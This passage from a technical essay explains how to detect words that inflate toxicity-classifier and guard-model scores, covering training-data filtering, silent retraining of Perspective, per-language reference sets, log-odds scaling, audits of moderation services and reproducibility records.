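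A rise of 0.03 in toxicity score would reclassify two of Kalra's example posts from non-toxic to toxic. One, which scored 0.172, says that travellers on a political march called "Bharat Jodo" now object to the name "Bharat". The other, which scored 0.174, says that a person who stays silent while his religion is attacked is already dead. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (2025) uses a cutoff of 0.61, chosen partly because of a survey of 17,280 people, so the same rise wouldn't change how the posts are classified there.

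### Filtering text before training a language model

Developers of language models have used even lower cutoffs to remove toxic text from training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model on a large collection of web pages and others on filtered versions of it. Removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

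These cutoffs are close to the scores of ordinary language. In Hede and colleagues' templates, reference words averaged 0.09 and sub-error triggers scored above 0.11. A filter at 0.1 would therefore keep a typical template sentence with a reference word but remove the same sentence with "priest". Web documents are longer, so a single word should matter less, but the word appears many times in a document about priests.

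The published shares allow a rough estimate of how many more documents a filter would remove. Suppose a subject's vocabulary raises the score of each document about it by 0.03, and these documents would otherwise score like the rest of the collection. The filter then also removes the documents on that subject that would have scored up to 0.03 below the cutoff. The estimate assumes scores are spread evenly between one cutoff and the next. The row for 0.5 uses the 0.6% of documents in the collection that score 0.5 or higher.

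| Cutoff | Kept without the rise | Kept with the rise | Loss of documents on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 77% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 9% | 60% |

The rise in scores hardly matters at a cutoff of 0.5, but at 0.05 it causes the filter to remove more than half of the documents on the subject that would otherwise have passed. The first two losses are probably overestimates, since fewer documents are likely to score near the top of each range, but the filter should still select more by vocabulary as the cutoff falls.

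Welbl and colleagues examined what the trained models wrote, though they didn't measure the removal of particular words. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the model filtered at 0.05. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The share of flagged outputs containing "gay" can rise even if the filtered model doesn't write about gay people more often. Suppose the unfiltered model produced 1,000 flagged outputs, 41 of them containing "gay". If filtering reduced the total to 100, of which 30 contained the word, the share would rise from 4.1% to 30% even though the number fell. Filtering removed much of the real abuse, so mistaken flags made up more of what was left. One of the researchers read 50 of the outputs and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. Human raters likewise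 found that, after the strongest measures against toxicity, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic. One of these, a description of a Belgian-style ale, scored 0.90.

At that point, a lower average score no longer shows that a model has become less abusive. A developer who keeps trying to reduce the score may only be teaching the model to avoid certain subjects.

The filtered models also got worse at predicting text about some groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.414 for women and 3.412 for men. Filtering raised the loss more for women than for men. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best.

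Raised scores for "she" and "her", which are both sub-error triggers, could explain the gap between female and male actors. But the filter may also have removed sexual content that mentions women more often than men. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could take documents that score just above the 0.05 cutoff, replace "she" and "her" with "he" and "his" or "him", and count how many drop below it.

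## Using the method on changing and newer classifiers

Hede and colleagues' cutoff of 0.11 applies only to the version of Perspective they tested, because another version may score the same reference words differently. If a later version gave the reference words a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the cutoff would be 0.05. A word scoring 0.08 would then be five standard deviations above the mean, but anyone still using the old cutoff would miss it.

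### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. It announced some updates in an online group but told users it could not announce them all. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, by Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues, rescored RealToxicityPrompts to measure how much the scores had changed. RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. Its creators had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's range and published the scores in 2020.

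Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023. They report 49% fewer openings scoring above 0.5, although the counts in their paper (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. The openings' average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or higher fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

Some of the largest drops were in harmless sentences with technical words:

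| Opening | Published score | Score in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arthropods are invertebrate animals that | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Motley Fool Australia Investing Bitcoin crashes | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Are you developing an IoT product | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Smartron is an Indian IoT company that | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The score for a third opening with "IoT" (Internet of Things) also fell from 0.77 to 0.02, so the older version had probably learned a false association with the abbreviation. A reference-set test might have flagged "IoT" as an error trigger in 2020 but not in 2023.

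Mixing old and new scores can also change a comparison between systems. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had scored its 37 models' outputs at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of them in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place (lower places are more toxic), although its outputs had not changed.

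Newly scored words can't be reliably compared with a published reference mean, because the classifier may have changed since the reference words were scored. The reference words need new scores every time, preferably in random order among the tested words, so that an update halfway through affects both groups.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores change. A reference set can serve as part of this control set, which should also include some words that scored high, because an update could correct the score for "IoT" without changing the scores of ordinary words.

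### A separate reference set for each language

The median German tweet about COVID-19 vaccines scored 0.132, above Hede and colleagues' cutoff for English words. Nogara and colleagues compared 10,000 of these tweets with English machine translations, and the German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085. For Italian tweets, the median difference was close to zero. German summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher than the English ones, so the problem was not limited to Twitter.

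The gap was larger for German tweets with higher scores (correlation 0.9), and Nogara and colleagues conclude that the bias is stronger for more toxic tweets. But part of this correlation arises because most English versions score close to zero, so the German score minus the English score is close to the German score itself. Because the gap varies from tweet to tweet, subtracting 0.085 from every German score would not be a reliable correction.

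A German reference set handles the shared part of the rise better. The following scores are invented:

| | Template score | Above an English cutoff of 0.11? | Above a German cutoff of 0.23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reference words | mean 0.17, standard deviation 0.03 | yes, on average | no, on average |
| Zahnarzt (dentist) | 0.18 | yes | no |
| Priester (priest) | 0.27 | yes | yes |

Nearly every German word scores above the English cutoff. "Priester" also scores above the German cutoff, so its score is high even for a German word. The German cutoff can't reveal effects that the reference words share, including the high scores for German as a whole. Finding those requires translated texts like the ones Nogara and colleagues used.

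Ten exact values also accounted for more than 10% of the German scores, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Nogara and colleagues looked for words that might cause this. The words most typical of the affected tweets were common ones such as "nicht" (not) and "die" (the), but tweets without these words showed the same pattern. A German reference set could therefore contain many identical scores, which makes a cutoff based on the median absolute deviation risky.

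### The end of Perspective and the archive of its scores

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February. As of early December, people with existing access could still score all of Hede and colleagues' template sentences in an afternoon. Those scores would be worth publishing because nobody will be able to produce them from January.

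For *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results for 5,897,618 texts. Each record has the time of the request and six scores, including toxicity. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts to respect the datasets' licences and access restrictions, so users have to get the texts from the original releases. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

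The archive can show which words go with higher scores in existing texts. It covers nearly two million news-site comments that human raters have also labelled. A researcher could compare the average score of harmless comments containing "toddler" with that of similar harmless comments without it. The difference might come from something else in the comments, such as anger about child abuse. Repeating the comparison for a reference set of a few hundred ordinary words would show how large such differences normally are.

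The archive also includes 89,483 template sentences from Dixon and colleagues' work, which allow controlled comparisons only between words the templates already contain. A new template, a new word or a real comment with one word swapped needs a new score from Perspective. Someone could train a model to predict the archived scores, but its errors would have to be much smaller than 0.02 to reproduce Hede and colleagues' cutoff.

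Perspective does not report its version, so an update during those three months could have gone unnoticed. Two German datasets offer a partial check because the archive contains two separately scored copies of each, with 10,994 and 1,983 records per copy. If the same text has different scores in the two copies, the model probably changed between the requests.

### Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint

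The method works on any classifier that returns a sufficiently detailed score.

| Classifier | Number to use as the score | Can the version be fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Its toxicity score | Yes, by keeping a copy of the model |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Its score for harassment or hate | Only while OpenAI offers the dated version |
| ShieldGemma | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | Yes, by keeping the model and the written policy |
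| Llama Guard | Probability of "unsafe" against "safe" | Yes, by keeping the model and the written policy |

Detoxify is the closest replacement because it gives a toxicity score and was trained on Jigsaw's public data. It probably shares some of Perspective's false associations because of that training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and that, according to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. Anyone can run it on their own computer, so there is no limit on requests. The original and "unbiased" versions score text differently, so each needs its own reference set.

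OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, none of them for toxicity. Harassment is the nearest category, while hate covers attacks on protected groups. Using the highest of the 13 as a toxicity score would be a mistake, because OpenAI defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", so "murdered" should raise that score even in a calm news report.

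Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation endpoint because the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" may change. However, OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which researchers should request instead. OpenAI can still shut down a dated version. According to its *Deprecations*, it shut down its previous moderation models, including "text-moderation-stable", on 27 October 2025 after six months' notice.

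OpenAI promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be much more consistent across future models, but its current guide warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Because this method can depend on differences of 0.02, it is safer to use a new reference set when the model changes.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce bias with artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was treated as hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was a random object, such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 artificial examples improved an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But a word like "Latino" would appear only in the set's hateful examples, which could strengthen the association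 that the method looks for. Other training data may offset this, and comparing "Latino" with ordinary words in neutral templates would help show whether it does.

### Guard models that read a written policy

A guard model is a language model that checks messages to and from an AI system. Many guard models take a written policy along with the text and output whether the text breaks it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that these models do not directly output a probability for each label, so a researcher has to calculate it.

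ShieldGemma's score shows how this works. Before answering, the model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next word. If *z*(Yes) and *z*(No) are the logits of its two possible answers, the score is

*p* = exp[*z*(Yes)] / (exp[*z*(Yes)] + exp[*z*(No)])

With logits of 1 for "Yes" and 5 for "No", *p* is about 0.018. The same calculation works for Llama Guard with "unsafe" and "safe". The calculation requires the logits, which a hosted version of the model may not provide. With only the final answer, a researcher can find error triggers but not sub-error triggers.

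A downloaded guard model stays the same, but its scores also depend on the policy. Adding one sentence to the policy lowered ShieldGemma's scores in Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs. The reference words therefore need new scores when the policy changes, just as they do when the model changes. A cutoff set for one guard model also can't be reused for another. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) warns that scores from ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are not directly comparable because the two models use different policies and scales.

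The templates may also need to change. WildGuard, for example, mainly classifies requests to an AI system, and "They whispered priest to themselves" is not a request. "Please write the word priest on the page" might be a fairer test.

### Scores crowded near zero

Some classifiers may give nearly all harmless text scores such as 0.0001 or 0.0004. Averaging these raw scores can hide large relative changes, because the template with the highest scores dominates the average. Log-odds avoid this. For a score *p*, the log-odds are

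*L*(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

In log-odds, a score of 0.5 becomes 0, and lower scores become negative. A score of 0.001 has odds of 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001001, whose natural logarithm is −6.91. For a guard model, the log-odds are *z*(Yes) − *z*(No), so the example with logits of 1 and 5 gives −4.

Here is a full conversion with invented scores:

| Template | Reference score | Log-odds | Tested word | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
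|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We wrote WORD on the page. | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.0010 | −6.91 | 2.30 |
| They whispered WORD to themselves. | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.0010 | −6.91 | 2.30 |
| I erased the word WORD from the page. | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 0.0020 | −6.21 | 2.30 |
| You didn't write WORD. | 0.0200 | −3.89 | 0.0200 | −3.89 | 0 |
| Did he say WORD? | 0.0004 | −7.82 | 0.0040 | −5.52 | 2.31 |
| **Average** | 0.0042 | −7.73 | 0.0056 | −5.89 | 1.84 |

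The tested word scores ten times as high as the reference words in four of the five templates. Suppose the scores of ordinary words typically vary by about 25% in each template. The standard deviation of the raw averages is then about 0.001. This puts the cutoff at about 0.006, and the method misses the word. In log-odds, the standard deviation is at most about 0.25, so the cutoff is no higher than −7.23, and the word, at −5.89, is far above it.

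Converting scores to log-odds also undoes the usual S-shaped scoring curve, so a word that adds the same amount of evidence everywhere raises the log-odds by the same amount in every template. Hede and colleagues' step from 0.09 to 0.11 is a rise of only 0.22 in log-odds, while the same 0.02 increase from 0.0001 would be a rise of 5.3.

However, log-odds make tiny differences look large. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 interests someone studying what a classifier has learned, but it hardly affects the average toxicity of a news programme. Publishing results on both scales lets readers judge whether a rise matters for their purpose. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which can result from rounding. If a service returns too few decimal places, ranking the words is safer than replacing the zeros with an arbitrary small number.

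### Audits of commercial services and guard models

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million requests to five commercial services in 2024. They used four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged in three of those datasets.

| Service | ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate) | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short, explicit posts) |
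|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% |

Perspective's false-alarm rate was 1.2% on one dataset and 42.3% on another, so one dataset isn't enough to judge a service's false-alarm rate. Some of the false alarms were also debatable. Two of the researchers reread a sample and classed about 13% of Perspective's as hateful.

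The same audit tested word swaps in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. "Gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with its majority counterpart, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by 0.05. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall, but the five words that contributed most to its false alarms on ToxiGen were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". In Hede and colleagues' test of Perspective, "gay", "kill" and "Muslim" were error triggers, and "Chinese" and "Christian" were sub-error triggers. The overlap between the two companies' classifiers is partly due to ToxiGen, which consists of statements about social groups.

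The audit finished on 18 August 2024, and OpenAI introduced its current moderation model on 26 September. The published figures for OpenAI therefore describe a model the company has since withdrawn and may not apply to its replacement.

Chance and Chang tested newer systems in November 2026 on the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 100 for each of three slurs. They compared the community raters' majority view of each use, as reclaimed or derogatory, with the outputs of four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10, slightly below chance, to 0.30. The raters considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have matched their view about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the instructions.

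WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the derogatory ones. It seems to be reacting to the slur alone, but it might also flag these posts with an ordinary word in place of the slur, because it was not built for this kind of text. Replacing the slur with reference words in the same posts would distinguish between the two explanations. The figures for OpenAI's moderation model are also hard to interpret, because Chance and Chang report written explanations from it, whereas OpenAI's guide describes only flags and scores.

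Other tests from 2026 used harmless sentences with suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* ran several guard models on Li and Liu's 339 sentences, a third of which contain three such words. In that third, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged one sentence, Llama Guard 4 flagged three, and Qwen3Guard flagged four. None of the three models wrongly flagged a sentence with only one suspicious word. These counts are too small to rank the models. The words also come from attacks on AI systems and may have little to do with toxicity. ShieldGemma gave no false alarms, but the words could still have raised some of its scores without causing one.

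*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model wrongly flagged harmless prompts containing "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a remedy that pairs each harmful training example with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, using much of the same vocabulary, for a total of 155,769 counterparts. This should weaken false associations for words that come up in discussions of harm. It may do less for a word like "sleet", which would rarely appear in either half of a pair, so testing ordinary vocabulary in bulk would still be useful.

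### What to record so that others can repeat the test

The following record would avoid problems such as the missing scores in Hede and colleagues' word lists:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Exact name and version, or a copy of the model file |
| Time | Date and time of every request |
| Score | Category used, with all available decimal places |
| Instructions | Full policy text and the two answer words, for guard models |
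| Templates | Every sentence exactly as sent, including punctuation, and its language |
| Tested words | The complete list, including unflagged words, and how the team chose it |
| Reference words | The complete list and the rule for choosing it |
| Cutoff | The formula and scale, chosen before scoring |
| Human judgements | Share of raters who found each word offensive, and who the raters were |
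| Results | One row per sentence, with its unrounded score |

For a general-purpose language model used as a classifier, Hartmann and colleagues also ask researchers to publish its settings and system prompt.

The team should score a control set of perhaps 100 template sentences at the start, middle and end of the run. Half could contain ordinary words, and the other half words that scored high in a trial run. An unchanged model should return the same scores each time, apart from small differences due to hardware or software. If the control scores change by more than that, the team should start again, because the tested words and the reference words may have been scored by different versions of the model.

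A second team using the same version of the classifier should get almost the same numbers. With a newer version, it is better to compare the lists of flagged words. If the old version flags 375 words and the new one flags 300, with 240 on both lists, the new version has dropped 135 words and added 60. Many of these may have been close to the cutoff, and the unrounded scores would show which words moved more than ordinary words normally do.
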